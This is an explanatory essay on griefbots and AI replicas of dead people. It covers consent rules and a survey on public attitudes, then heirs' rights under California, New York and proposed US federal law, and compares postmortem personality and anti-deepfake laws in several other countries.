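The most serious objection to Haneman's deletion right is that it is too broad. Many people would hate to become a chatbot but would still want their grandchildren to read their letters. A directive against AI use would let them refuse the chatbot without having the letters deleted.

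### When the dead said nothing

Joshua Barbeau simulated his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, eight years after she died of a rare liver disease. He used Project December, a site built by Jason Rohrer, a video game programmer who had been experimenting with large language models. According to Online Journalism Awards' *The Jessica Simulation*, the site offered built-in artificial personalities and let users create their own. The reporter Jason Fagone told Apple News that Barbeau wanted to say things he wished he had said while Pereira was alive. IFLScience's *Project December* reports that when Barbeau was asked whether such chatbots could feel love, he called it an illusion, then added "Probably... I think". After reading part of Barbeau's conversation with the simulation, Rohrer wrote that he was "kinda scared of the possibilities".

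Pereira's silence is not evidence of consent or refusal, because the technology did not exist in her lifetime. Most people who have ever died are in the same position, so any rule for them has to be a default. It can either permit a model unless the person objected (opt-out) or prohibit one unless the person agreed (opt-in).

A survey experiment from August 2023 offers some evidence about public opinion. In the survey, 222 adults in the United States read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends consider a service that would recreate her as a "virtual android" from the texts, recordings and images she left. Respondents rated the plan on a five-point scale three times: first without knowing Catherine's wishes, then assuming that her parents agreed, and finally after reading either that she had agreed or that she had refused. Respondents were randomly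 assigned to one of these two versions.

| What respondents knew | Acceptable | Neutral | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes unknown | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Wishes unknown, parents agree | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| Catherine had agreed | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| Catherine had refused | 3% | 8% | 89% |

Nearly all respondents opposed recreating Catherine if she had refused, and a quarter still opposed it if she had consented. Her parents' agreement increased support somewhat, but not to a majority. When respondents imagined themselves in her place, 59% would not have wanted their friends to recreate them and 28% would.

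The numbers may overstate the opposition to griefbots in general. The first two questions about acceptability included an instruction to consider "major concerns such as ethics and privacy", which may have lowered those ratings, although the story also described the friends' hope of easing their sadness. The survey was small, and its one story was about friends and an android. People might be more sympathetic to a widow using a text chatbot. The experiment also had no group that received no new information, so it measured the gap between consent and refusal but not how much each one changed opinion by itself.

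The researcher tentatively favoured opt-in, using a simple model in which recording a wish, in a will or otherwise, takes some trouble. Under opt-in, people record consent only if being recreated is worth more to them than the trouble, while under opt-out they object only if they dislike the idea by more than the trouble. Everyone with milder feelings gets the default. If most people are against being recreated, opt-in also means that fewer people have to file anything.

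The case for an opt-in rule is weakest when it comes to relatives. Some people who would mildly dislike a griefbot leave behind a partner who badly wants one, and the rule may then do more harm than good. The researcher answered that relatives usually feel as the dead person did, and that relatives who want a replica could compensate the person for agreeing. But they can only make that bargain before the death, and Barbeau found Project December eight years after his fiancée died.

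Opt-in is still the better rule for companies, mostly because a wrong approval does more damage than a wrong refusal. After a wrong refusal, mourners still have their letters and photographs. People who died without hearing of such models also had little chance to object to them.

### Must both sides agree?

The mutual-consent rule that Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend goes further than opt-in because it requires consent from both the person the griefbot imitates and the person who will talk to it. The Bommers come close to satisfying it. Michael agreed to the AI, and Anett agreed to try it on the understanding that she could close it whenever she liked. She can withdraw her consent at any time, but his became permanent when he died, which is a reason to hold his to a much higher standard at the outset.

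Barbeau's case fails the part of the test that concerns Pereira. People can reasonably disagree about whether he should have been prevented from using Project December. He talked to the simulation in private and knew what it was, and Pereira might have been glad. Under the rule, that possibility is not enough, which seems right for a business that sells such conversations but too strict as a judgment on him.

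A consent rule is even less useful in the case of Robert Scott of North Carolina, who lost three daughters, one through a miscarriage and one shortly after birth. He told reporters that he uses companion apps to talk with characters that imitate them, and asks questions such as "how was school?" Two of the girls never had a view on anything, and they left almost no data to protect. Forbidding the conversations because those two never consented would apply the rule where it no longer serves its purpose.

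Mutual consent can also leave out people with a legitimate complaint. If Mara and her daughter both want a griefbot, Mara's son may still have to hear about it at family dinners, and some of the stories on the tapes may belong to Mara's people. Mutual consent is best treated as the minimum a provider must obtain before opening an account. Requiring it wouldn't stop someone from typing a description of the dead person into a general chatbot.

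### What a usable directive would say

If Mara were still alive, she could settle much of this in a directive. It should give separate answers about the tapes and letters, her voice and likeness, and new first-person statements, because a single yes to "AI use" would leave her family with the same argument they have now. She might let the university play her recorded stories in answer to visitors' questions and refuse everything else.

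If she does allow new statements, she needs to list the subjects the model may discuss and say how it should handle others, perhaps by replying that she never spoke about them. She should address advertising separately. She should also try the system while she can, as Bommer did, and keep a set of questions with the answers she accepts. When the provider changes the underlying model, someone can run those questions again and leave the griefbot switched off if the new answers are wrong.

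A person who consents before death to an AI model that speaks for her has to say who may talk to it, and whether that includes children or the public. She cannot give permission for other people's secrets, or for stories that also belong to others.

Someone must be in charge of the AI after the person dies. ElderLawAnswers suggests a digital executor with explicit authority to manage, pause or delete it, because one child may find it comforting while another finds it a violation. The executor should not be the provider, and preferably not the person who uses the griefbot most. It would also be sensible to let the executor narrow the permission the person gave but never widen it, so that no heir can make public an AI that was approved only for private use.

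The directive needs to cover funding and how the arrangement ends. The same guide recommends a fund for subscriptions and upkeep, since an unpaid bill could erase the AI. Mara could set an expiry date, as Williams did for his ban. She could also require the company to return the recordings and delete the model and the cloned voice if it closes, is sold or changes its business, unless her executor agrees otherwise.

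A refusal can be much shorter than a consent, but Mara's should state whether it covers private use by her family and whether she wants her data deleted or only kept away from AI. Under the American model law, a forgotten setting in an online account can override her will, so she must make sure the two match. Her relatives may not read the will until weeks after the funeral, and her daughter could build a chatbot in an evening, so Mara should tell them now and send the university a copy.

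## Which heirs can say yes or no under United States law?

Mara died without a will and left no directive about her voice, so someone else has to answer the company. In the United States, the power to answer comes mostly from the right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Each state makes its own rules, and in some states the right continues after death. This postmortem right passes to heirs much like other property, and they can license it, sell it or refuse every offer.

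California's version began with a lawsuit over Bela Lugosi, the actor who played Dracula. Some people took the 1979 decision by the state's highest court to mean that a celebrity's right of publicity ended at death. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836* (2024), the legislature responded in 1984 with a law that is now section 3344.1 of the Civil Code. The heirs' right lasted 50 years after the death at first, and a 1999 amendment extended it to 70. The bill itself, sponsored by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, added a rule about digital replicas in 2024.

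The union wanted families to be able to tell a producer, "No, they did not want this, please stop," according to its statement in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1836* (2024). That argument rests on the dead person's wishes, but the right of publicity has a different origin. In 1977 the US Supreme Court let a human cannonball sue a television station that had broadcast his entire act, and it described the right as a way for performers to profit from their work, with little bearing on feelings or reputation. California's statute follows that idea and does not require an heir to consider what Mara wanted.

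### What passes to the heirs

Under section 3344.1, as published by Counsel Stack, the right exists only for a "deceased personality", meaning someone whose name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness had commercial value when she died, or gained it because she died. She need not have made any money from it. A storyteller whose recordings sold a few hundred copies may not qualify, but suppose that Mara does.

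The older part of the statute covers using her name, voice or likeness on products, or to advertise or sell goods and services. Anyone who does this without consent owes the heirs $750 or their actual damages, whichever is greater, plus the profits. The part added by AB 1836 covers producing, distributing or making available a digital replica of her in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording, such as a film or a song. The minimum for this is $10,000. The replica must be highly realistic and readily identifiable as her voice or visual likeness, in a performance she never gave or one that somebody has materially altered.

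A will, trust or contract determines who holds these rights, even if it doesn't mention them. If Mara had signed a will leaving "everything else" to her sister, the sister would now control her voice. Without a will, the statute divides the rights among close family. A surviving spouse takes everything if there are no children or grandchildren. Otherwise, the spouse takes half and the children share the other half. Parents inherit only if there is no spouse, child or grandchild. If there are no parents either, the rights end. Siblings, friends and Mara's council receive nothing unless she named them.

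Among heirs who inherit this way, those who together hold "more than a one-half interest" may exercise the rights on behalf of all. Mara's husband holds 1/2, and each of her two children holds 1/4.

| Who agrees | Combined share | Enough to consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Husband alone | 1/2 | No |
| Both children, without the husband | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | No |
| Husband and one child | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 | Yes |
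| One child alone | 1/4 | No |

A company that has only the husband's signature would have a weak argument that one heir's consent is enough for a replica. The argument would rely on a difference in wording, since the older rule requires consent from "the person or persons" who hold the right, while the replica rule requires it from "a person" who does. But both rules refer to the same subdivision on consent, which leads back to the majority rule when the dead person left no will.

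The husband therefore has a veto, since no combination of heirs holds more than half without him. The children have a veto only if they act together. If the daughter sides with her father, the son's objection has no legal effect. The majority must act for the benefit of all the owners, so the son can presumably expect a quarter of the fee, but the statute gives him no right to be consulted.

The same rule gives other families different results. If a widow dies leaving one child, that child decides alone. Three children with no surviving parent hold a third each, so any two can overrule the other. If Mara's son had died before her and left three children, they would share his quarter, and two of them would have to agree before it counted for either side. A man who married Mara a month before she died would hold the same half as a husband of forty years. Although the shares are a reasonable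 way to divide money, they are a poor guide to who knew what she thought.

### When the shares are equal

If the husband wants the model and both children oppose it, each side holds exactly half and neither can consent. A company that goes ahead anyway risks paying damages, so in theory a deadlock has the same effect as a refusal.

It is less clear whether the children could enforce that refusal. California makes the maker of an unauthorized replica liable to "any injured party", and any heir acting alone can register a claim with the Secretary of State, though heirs cannot recover damages for uses before they register. But the majority rule applies to exercising the rights under the section, and the company could argue that suing is an exercise of those rights. If a court agreed, two children with half the interest could not sue, and no one would challenge the company even though it lacked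 permission.

Mara could have prevented this by leaving the right to one person. If she had left it to several, she would have been wise to say how they should decide, because the statute's majority rule appears in the part about heirs who inherit without a will.

Heirs can also sell their shares. The company could buy the husband's half and the daughter's quarter, and then consent to its own use. The legal scholar Rothman (2024), in *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead*, criticised an early draft of AB 1836 for keeping the right freely transferable. She argued that this invites companies to prey on aging celebrities, and she would bar transfers to unrelated third parties before and after death. She also pointed out that the estate tax values property at its highest and best use. For a famous face, that means full commercial use, so a family may owe tax on that value even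 if it intends to refuse every offer. These criticisms still apply to the final law, because it did not change this.

### New York's narrower circle

New York had no postmortem right until recently. Section 50-f of its Civil Rights Law now protects people for 40 years after death, but only if they were domiciled (had their permanent home) in the state when they died. Ochoa notes in *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect* that they must also have died on or after 29 May 2021. California's law also covers people who died before it existed.

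The current text, in Counsel Stack's *§ 50-F — Right of publicity*, covers two categories of dead people. A "deceased personality" is someone whose name, voice or likeness has commercial value, as in California, and the heirs can stop the use of any of these on products and in advertising. A "deceased performer" is a deceased personality who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. Only performers' heirs can object to a digital replica in a film, a sound recording or a live musical performance. That protection doesn't cover novelists or politicians, and it probably doesn't cover Mara, unless a court counts storytelling as acting.

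On 11 December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to New York's rule on replicas of the dead. Under the earlier rule, recorded in the New York State Senate's *Right of publicity* (2022), heirs could object to a replica in a film only if it played a fictional character in a scripted work and was likely to make the public think they had authorized it. A studio could avoid liability by stating conspicuously in the credits and advertisements that the heirs had not authorized it. The amendment removed both the deception requirement and the disclaimer defence, so a producer now needs consent even if the replica is clearly labelled and nobody is fooled.

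The same bill may have reduced the number of performers the law protects. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) replaced "natural person" with "personality" in the definition of a performer. An obscure working actor used to qualify by occupation alone, but the actor's heirs now apparently also have to show that the voice or likeness had commercial value.

A violator owes the heirs $2,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the violation, and a court may add punitive damages. Someone who uses a replica is liable only if they knew that it was a replica and that the right holder had not authorized it.

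When a New Yorker dies without a will, the state's ordinary inheritance rules set the shares, and owners need at least 51 percent to exercise the rights. If those rules gave Mara's family the same halves and quarters, the results in the table would be the same. New York's 51 percent rule also covers enforcing the rights, a point California leaves open. Two children who hold half between them therefore can't consent or sue on their own. If their father favours the model, a company could go ahead without valid permission and face no claim under this statute. New York requires the majority to act in good faith towards the other owners and to account to them for their share. An outvoted child could complain that the majority had breached those duties, but couldn't use them to stop the model.

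*New York State of Mind*, a guide by the law firm DWT, explains that New York's statute lets a producer use a replica without consent to portray a dead celebrity as herself in a documentary or docudrama, but requires consent to cast the replica in a fictional role. The reasoning is economic, since the celebrity would have been paid for the role. An actress's heirs can therefore stop a studio from casting her replica as a detective, but may be unable to stop a film in which the replica, playing the actress, says things she never said. The statute allows "some degree" of fictionalization in such portrayals and does not specify how much.

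### Tennessee and Congress

Tennessee also passed a digital replica law in 2024, the ELVIS Act, which added voices to the state's existing protection of names and likenesses. Protection varies by state, and some members of Congress want a national right to replace or supplement the state laws. Their bill is the NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe).

The bill would cover more people than California or New York law does. Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's text, the right survives death whether or not the person ever exploited it commercially, so Mara would qualify without anyone having to prove that her voice was worth money. Executors, heirs and people named in a will could license the right, according to the version Congress published after the committee's vote.

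That version gives the heirs ten years of exclusive control after the death, and longer if they can show active and authorized public use of the voice or likeness. The right ends no later than 70 years after death, according to IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). The extension wrongly favors heirs who license replicas. They can keep the power to refuse others for decades by licensing a replica every few years, while heirs who want no replica at all would lose that power after ten years. Under this rule alone, a family that wanted a 25-year ban on commercial use, as Robin Williams did, would lose control fifteen years before the ban ended.

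Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) reports a new exclusion for nonprofit libraries, archives and accredited educational institutions that act without any commercial purpose. Under it, the university that holds Mara's tapes might be able to build a talking Mara for its students without asking her family, but a company that wanted to sell one would still need consent.

None of this is law. The committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, but Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Heirs still rely on state law, and their rights can depend on where the dead person had a permanent home and where the use took place. Federal policy could also weaken state protection. On the day Hochul signed New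 York's amendment, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding burdensome state AI laws. But in *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images*, Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Kastelic suggest the administration may treat rights in a person's name and likeness as outside the order's scope.

### Griefbots that slip through

Most griefbots imitate people whose voices had no market value, and the California and New York statutes give their families no rights. Rothman sees no good reason why our loved ones should be open to reanimation without permission just because they weren't successful performers. She is right if the statutes are meant to protect the wishes of the dead and their families, since a bus driver's children can mind as much as a film star's. Excluding these families makes sense only if the purpose is to protect income.

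The digital replica rules also don't cover text-only chatbots, because a replica has to reproduce a voice or a visual likeness. Mara's heirs would have to rely on the older rule. Under it, a company that sells subscriptions to "Talk to Mara" seems to need consent to use her name if her identity had commercial value. The company might reply that the chatbot is entertainment or a literary work, which California exempts from that rule. Even if the exemption doesn't apply, the heirs could use the statute to object only to the use of her name, not to the opinions the chatbot invents for her.

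The drafters of the replica rules were plainly thinking of films and songs, and even a cloned voice may fall outside the rules if it only speaks live. California's rule covers replicas in an "audiovisual work or sound recording", and New York defines sound recordings as the result of fixing sounds in some medium. A telephone chatbot that composes its answers live and keeps no recording is hard to fit into either. A talking avatar on a screen fits better, since it consists of related images with sound.

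Private use mostly does not require the heirs' consent. California's statute has no exemption for a widower who makes a griefbot of his wife for his own use. Although its replica rule applies to anyone who "produces" a replica, a later subdivision limits liability to use on products, goods or services, or in selling them, and he sells nothing. (A studio might cite the same subdivision to defend a feature film, though a court would probably hesitate to read it in a way that cancels the rule on films.) A company that builds the griefbot for him is selling a service, so the heirs of a famous person may have a claim against the company even though they have none against him.

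### Speech that needs nobody's permission

A family with a veto could license a flattering film and threaten to sue over a truthful one. After 60 years, the rights might belong to a great-grandchild who never met the person, or to a company that bought them. Historians and satirists have never needed approval from such owners to write about the dead, and there is a strong case that using new tools should not change that.

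California has long accepted much of this argument. The older rule does not apply to plays, books, newspapers, films, songs or single works of art, unless they are really advertisements. In 1997 a federal appeals court relied on that exemption to reject a suit by Fred Astaire's widow, Robyn Astaire, over dance-lesson videos that included clips from his films. She and the actors' union then backed a bill that at one stage would have denied the exemption to works that digitally altered a dead celebrity's image. The film studios called this provision too broad, and the legislature removed it in 1999, along with one extending defamation law to the dead. AB 1836 revived the restriction on digitally altered works 25 years later.

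Its opponents included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which argued that the bill protected no living person, only people hoping to get rich from someone else's identity. The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups, including CCIA (2024), which published their joint letter, told the Senate committee that a company offering a general AI system cannot foresee everything its users will make. They asked the legislature to limit liability to people who knowingly used a replica without consent, to restrict the definition to highly realistic replicas, and to exempt all uses protected by the First Amendment.

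They got part of what they wanted. The final definition requires a highly realistic representation, but California did not adopt the knowledge requirement, which New York did. There is no general First Amendment exemption either. Instead, the law lists uses that need no consent:

- news, public affairs and sports broadcasts
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- portrayals of the person as herself in a documentary, or in a historical or biographical manner, with some degree of fictionalization, unless the maker intends to pass the work off as an authentic recording and succeeds
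- fleeting or incidental uses
- advertisements for any of these works

An earlier draft allowed these uses only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protected them. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the large film studios, complained that a filmmaker would have to win a constitutional argument before relying on any exemption. The bill's author then deleted the phrase.

The estate of George Carlin, a stand-up comedian who died in 2008, sued the media company Dudesy in January 2024 over an hour-long special it had made with AI, titled "George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead". The estate's claims included a violation of his right of publicity. The parties settled within about two months, and Dudesy agreed to take the special off the internet and to stop using Carlin's image, voice or likeness without permission. No court ruled on the claims, so the case is evidence that a lawsuit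 can stop a replica, but not that the law was on the estate's side. SAG-AFTRA itself thought that California law at the time arguably allowed unauthorized replicas in entertainment.

Dudesy would probably have won under an earlier draft of AB 1836, which exempted any audiovisual work that showed a person as himself without passing for a genuine recording. Nobody could have mistaken the special for one, because its premise was that Carlin was dead and glad of it. The final version requires a documentary, historical or biographical treatment, and a set of new jokes hardly qualifies. Dudesy could still have called the special satire, and the jokes may well have been satirical. The estate's best answer would be that the exemption protects satire that uses a replica to make its point, while Dudesy used Carlin's voice to perform stand-up, as Carlin himself did. New York's exemption for a performer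 "as themself" doesn't require a biographical treatment, so a similar special about a New York comedian might need nobody's consent.

California courts also protect a work under the First Amendment only if it adds enough to the celebrity's likeness. The state's highest court set this test in 2001, when it ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with plain drawings of the Three Stooges, a comedy trio. Two years later it protected a comic book that turned two musicians into half-human worms. In 2011 an appeals court sided with the band No Doubt over a video game with realistic avatars of its members, even though players could make the avatars sing songs the band would have objected to. The Assembly committee concluded from such cases that a suit over a lifelike replica doing what the celebrity used to do would generally survive, but conceded that it was uncertain how old doctrine would apply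 to new technology.

The Motion Picture Association preferred a 2016 federal decision about the film *The Hurt Locker*. An army sergeant said the main character was based on him, and the court held that applying the right of publicity to the film would violate the First Amendment. The court treated him as a private person who had not worked to build a marketable persona. The association added that a dead performer has no employment to protect, and that American law has traditionally not recognised defamation of the dead. The committee answered that legislators can have good reason to protect the dead and their families even if they have not done so before.

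These decisions make Rothman's proposal harder to carry out. Courts have been most willing to uphold publicity rights for people who spent years making their identity valuable, which a bus driver has not done. A law covering everyone would need a different justification, such as privacy or respect for the dead, and the sergeant's case suggests that judges may be sceptical of it. But that case concerned an actor in a story, not a copy of the man's own voice. If Congress passes the NO FAKES Act, courts will probably have to decide whether that difference matters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the bill. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) calls it another layer of internet censorship, partly because of how it would make platforms remove material.

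The best reply to the free-speech objection is that a replica rule restricts one technique and leaves the subject open to everyone. A critic can still quote Carlin, mock him, write a novel about him or hire an impressionist, but cannot use a replica to make Carlin appear to say the critic's words. This is a modest loss for a finished work, and the exemptions reduce it further. A documentary maker who uses a synthetic voice to read a dead senator's real letters, and discloses it, should not need the family's permission, and California does not require it.

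The exemptions suit a conversation much less well than a film. A film has a fixed script, so a judge can watch it and classify it as biography or satire. A museum avatar may quote a letter to one visitor and give the next an opinion about social media. Unlike the quotation, the opinion is difficult to defend as history. This problem does not arise for Theodore Roosevelt, since even California's 70 years of protection would have run out in 1989. If a museum wanted to rely on the exemption for someone who died last year, the safest choice would be an avatar that keeps to the record and declines other questions.

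## What do laws outside the United States say?

California lets heirs license a dead person's voice without considering what the person wanted, because its statute treats the voice mainly as property. In other countries, the power to act after a death may belong to any close relative, to someone the dead person chose, or to nobody. Much of the difference comes from whether a country is protecting the commercial value of the person's name, the person's dignity, or the family's feelings.

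Many civil-law countries, which base their private law on comprehensive codes, recognise personality rights. These protect dignity, image and name more broadly than the American right of publicity does. Legislators and judges developed them for the living, and courts have had to work out what remains of them after death.

### Dignity and money in Germany

Germany's leading case is about Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, which portrays an actor who advances his career under the Nazis. Readers recognised the character as Gustaf Gründgens, a famous actor who died in 1963, and his adopted son sued to stop a West German edition. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court let the ban stand after its judges divided evenly. It held that the right to develop one's personality ends at death, because only a living person can exercise it, but that the state's duty to protect human dignity continues. A grave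 distortion of a dead person's life can therefore be unlawful. The court added that the need for protection shrinks as memory of the dead person fades.

After Marlene Dietrich died in 1992, the producer of a musical about her licensed her name to a carmaker for a special-edition car, and her daughter sued. In 1999 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, held that the commercial part of Dietrich's personality right had passed to her heirs, who could claim damages from anyone who exploited it without permission. But it also held that heirs may use this right only in line with the dead person's express or presumed wishes.

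The two parts can belong to different people. If Mara had lived in Germany and left everything to her sister, the sister would hold the commercial part. Mara's husband and children could still object to a degrading portrayal, unless Mara had chosen somebody else to defend her.

The Dietrich rule suits AI models better than California's system of shares because it requires heirs to ask what Mara would have wanted. Michael Bommer lived in Berlin and described his AI as a memoir for the next generations, so his heirs would have trouble justifying a car advertisement in his voice. But the heirs who must interpret his wishes may also collect the fee. If they all agree on a use he would have disliked, it is unclear who could stop them, unless the use also offends his dignity.

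In Germany, commercial protection lasts ten years after death. During that time, a 1907 statute requires the relatives' consent to publish the dead person's image. The relatives are the spouse and children, or the parents if there is no spouse or child, and the statute appears to require all of them to agree. In 2006 the Federal Court of Justice applied the same ten years to the commercial part of the personality right, in a dispute over an internet address containing the name of the actor Klaus Kinski.

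Protection of dignity has no fixed end date. In 1989, more than thirty years after the painter Emil Nolde died, the court allowed the foundation that looks after his legacy to demand the removal of his forged signature from paintings. This is probably the closest German precedent for attributed speech, because somebody had presented new work as a dead man's own. But the foundation objected to the signature, and a museum avatar that clearly presents its sentences as machine-generated doesn't sign them in the same way.

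Germany's Constitutional Court has also considered invented speech. In a 1980 case brought by the politician Erhard Eppler, it held that the personality right can protect people from having invented statements attributed to them. But Eppler was alive, and only the narrower protection of dignity remains after death. A fabricated confession to a crime would probably violate that protection, while a mild opinion about social media probably would not. The husband who builds a kind griefbot for himself faces little legal risk under either part, because he neither sells it nor publishes his wife's image.

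### When one relative can object

Under China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, a dead person's spouse, children and parents may bring a claim if someone infringes the person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. Other close relatives, such as siblings and grandchildren, may do so only if none of these is alive. A separate article extends the rules on likeness to the voice. The code sets no fixed term for the protection, so in practice it lasts as long as a close relative is alive to bring a claim. Strangers used AI to animate the singer Qiao Renliang after his death, and his family would have a claim under these rules.

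The code also has no majority rule like California's. Mara's son could sue without his father's or sister's signature, although a court would have to decide how much their approval counted against him. The code forbids making someone's likeness without consent, as well as publishing it, so even a private avatar might break the law. Courts may be reluctant to apply that rule, which was written with living people in mind, to a widower at home. A text-only chatbot would instead raise a question about her name and her private messages.

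China also regulates the companies. Its rules on "deep synthesis", meaning the use of AI to generate or alter images, voices and other content, require providers to label this content and reduce the risk that people mistake it for authentic material, as IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) explains. Providers of tools that edit faces or voices must also prompt users to notify the person concerned and get their separate consent. Nobody can notify Mara, and the rule names no one to ask in her place. Labelling protects viewers from mistakes but gives her relatives no additional say.

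Under a Spanish law of 1982 on honour, privacy and image, a person can name in her will who may bring a claim after her death. She can name an organisation, so Mara could have named her people's council. If she named nobody, any spouse, descendant, ancestor or sibling who was alive when she died may bring a claim without the others. Unusually, if no such relative exists, the public prosecutor may act for up to 80 years after the death, including at the request of an interested person.

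Under Brazil's Civil Code, a surviving spouse or any relative up to the fourth degree, which includes first cousins, may demand an end to a violation of a dead person's personality rights. For the use of an image, a second article limits this right to the spouse, ascendants and descendants.

Unlike California's law, these rules protect a child who is outvoted. They can also give an estranged relative the same right to sue as a devoted one, and the estranged relative may sue for reasons that have little to do with the dead person. But these are only rights to object, and none clearly lets a single relative license new speech.

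### Where the claim ends at death

After the Bollywood actor Sushant Singh Rajput died in June 2020, his father, Krishna Kishore Singh, asked the Delhi High Court to stop a film based on his son's life. In July 2023 the court refused to halt its streaming. It held that the actor's rights to privacy, publicity and personality had ended with his death, so his father could not inherit them. It also noted that the filmmakers had used publicly available information.

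A single judge made this ruling on an interim request, and the film was a dramatisation with actors, so a later court could treat a cloned voice differently. But the reasoning on inheritance does not depend on the technology. If the right to control a likeness dies with its owner, a father has no more claim against a replica than against a film, unless he can show a separate wrong, such as fraud or copyright infringement.

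The estates lawyer writing in National Magazine finds a similar gap in most of Canada. Statutes in British Columbia, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland and Labrador expressly end privacy claims at death, and the lawyer found no court elsewhere in the country that has extended them past it. The claim most likely to survive is one against appropriating someone's personality for profit. In *Gould Estate v. Stoddart Publishing*, a dispute over a book about the pianist Glenn Gould, the trial judge suggested that this right might pass to heirs. The Court of Appeal did not decide the question, and no reported decision has adopted the suggestion since. Even if a court did, the claim would cover only commercial use.

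Canadian law can help relatives collect the material for a griefbot. Prince Edward Island, New Brunswick, Saskatchewan and Yukon have statutes that give executors access to a dead person's accounts and photographs but set no rules on what anyone may then build from them. The federal privacy statute exempts whatever people do for "personal or domestic purposes". A bill introduced in June 2026 would rewrite the statute but keep the substance of that exemption.

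Quebec, Canada's civil-law province, gave families more control until 2002, when the legislature removed heirs from the Civil Code provision that required their consent to use a dead person's image. The courts have not yet settled what protection remains. The lawyer's proposal for the whole country would let the next of kin decide when the dead person left no instructions, but would require them to follow what she would have wanted. This is similar to the German rule on Dietrich's name, but it would also cover people whose names were never worth money.

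The United Kingdom has no general right to control one's image or voice, even for the living. Nobody can sue for defamation of the dead, and data protection law covers only living people. But the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people a smaller protection, the right not to be falsely named as the author of a literary work, which their personal representatives can enforce for 20 years after their death. A publisher who issued an AI model's stories as Mara's own might infringe this right. The company could reply that the model's sentences are not a "work", or that a labelled chatbot does not name anyone as their author. The right is much less useful against an avatar that only talks.

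Australian law gives families even less protection. *Your Digital Afterlife Is Here* (Potter, 2026) explains that people there do not own their voice or likeness. Copyright can protect the recordings and typed answers that someone gives a company to build a digital twin, but probably not what the twin produces, because no human wrote it. Potter thinks an author's moral rights against false attribution would not apply to the twin for the same reason. Control of the output therefore depends on the contract. The company's terms may claim ownership of the output or reserve extensive rights to reuse it, and the person who accepted them has died and cannot renegotiate. Relatives who never signed anything may have no basis to object.

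### New rights against digital imitations

Denmark has attracted more attention than any of these countries because it plans to give everyone a right against realistic digital imitations. Nine parties agreed on the plan in June 2025. The government moved the start date of the resulting draft from March to July 2026, but missed that date too. On 8 October 2026 the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill in parliament and said she hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

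*Proposal for Act amending the Copyright Act* (2025), which contains the draft and the ministry's notes, would prohibit making a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics, including appearance, voice and movements, available to the public without that person's consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the year of death. It would cover all natural persons, including foreigners, whether or not their likeness ever had commercial value, so Mara would qualify.

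The ministry justifies the 50 years of protection on the grounds that an imitation soon after a death may offend the surviving relatives, and that false imitations may distort a society's view of its own history. It limits the term because protection without end would restrict expression too much. In its notes on the term, the ministry appeals to the interests of the family and the public, but not to the dead person's own wishes. Offence felt "in close temporal connection" with a death is a better argument for ten years than for 50.

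The draft is less clear about who may consent. It requires consent from "the person imitated", who can't give it after death. Performers have a separate right in their performances, and for that right the draft adopts copyright's inheritance rules, so a dead singer's heirs could presumably consent. The provision for everyone else contains no such rule. Relatives might be allowed to consent, which would fit the ministry's concern for their feelings. On a literal reading, though, nobody could publish a realistic imitation of an ordinary dead person for 50 years unless she had agreed while alive. That would amount to an opt-in rule, but Danish courts would have to infer it because the text doesn't state it.

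Under the draft, consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and whoever publishes the imitation must prove it. A widower like Alan Hamel, who says his wife agreed to an AI twin decades ago, would need more than his own recollection. People can withdraw consent while they are alive, but only for later publication. According to the notes, ordinary people's characteristics are too closely tied to identity to be licensed collectively, but organisations are expected to manage performers' rights collectively.

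The right is mainly for getting content removed. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes it as a legal basis for using the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms handle reports of illegal content. Breaking the general rule carries no criminal penalty, although Danish criminal law already punishes some treatment of the dead. According to Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, it covers unjustified disclosure of a dead person's private images, and defamation of the dead, with protection against defamation normally lasting 20 years. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the October bill would allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless they amount to seriously dangerous misinformation.

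The Danish draft barely applies to a mourner's griefbot. It does not cover private sharing, such as the ministry's example of showing an imitation at a private party, or a text-only chatbot, which copies no physical characteristic. A clearly labelled imitation is also normally exempt, because the draft covers only imitations that people could confuse with the real person. The EU's AI Act already requires anyone deploying a system that produces deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial, so a museum that does this with a prominent notice will usually fall outside the Danish draft. This is sensible if the aim is to stop deception, but Mara might have objected just as strongly to a labelled imitation.

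In March 2026, Cyprus's parliament passed Law 29(I)/2026, which Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* describes as the first EU law to regulate deepfakes expressly through copyright. Parliament passed it without public consultation or parliamentary debate. The law closely follows the Danish draft, including protection for 50 years after death, but adds criminal penalties. It doesn't state whether the right can be licensed or transferred, or regulate who controls a likeness after death. An estate may therefore claim the power to license a dead person's image in ways they never authorized.

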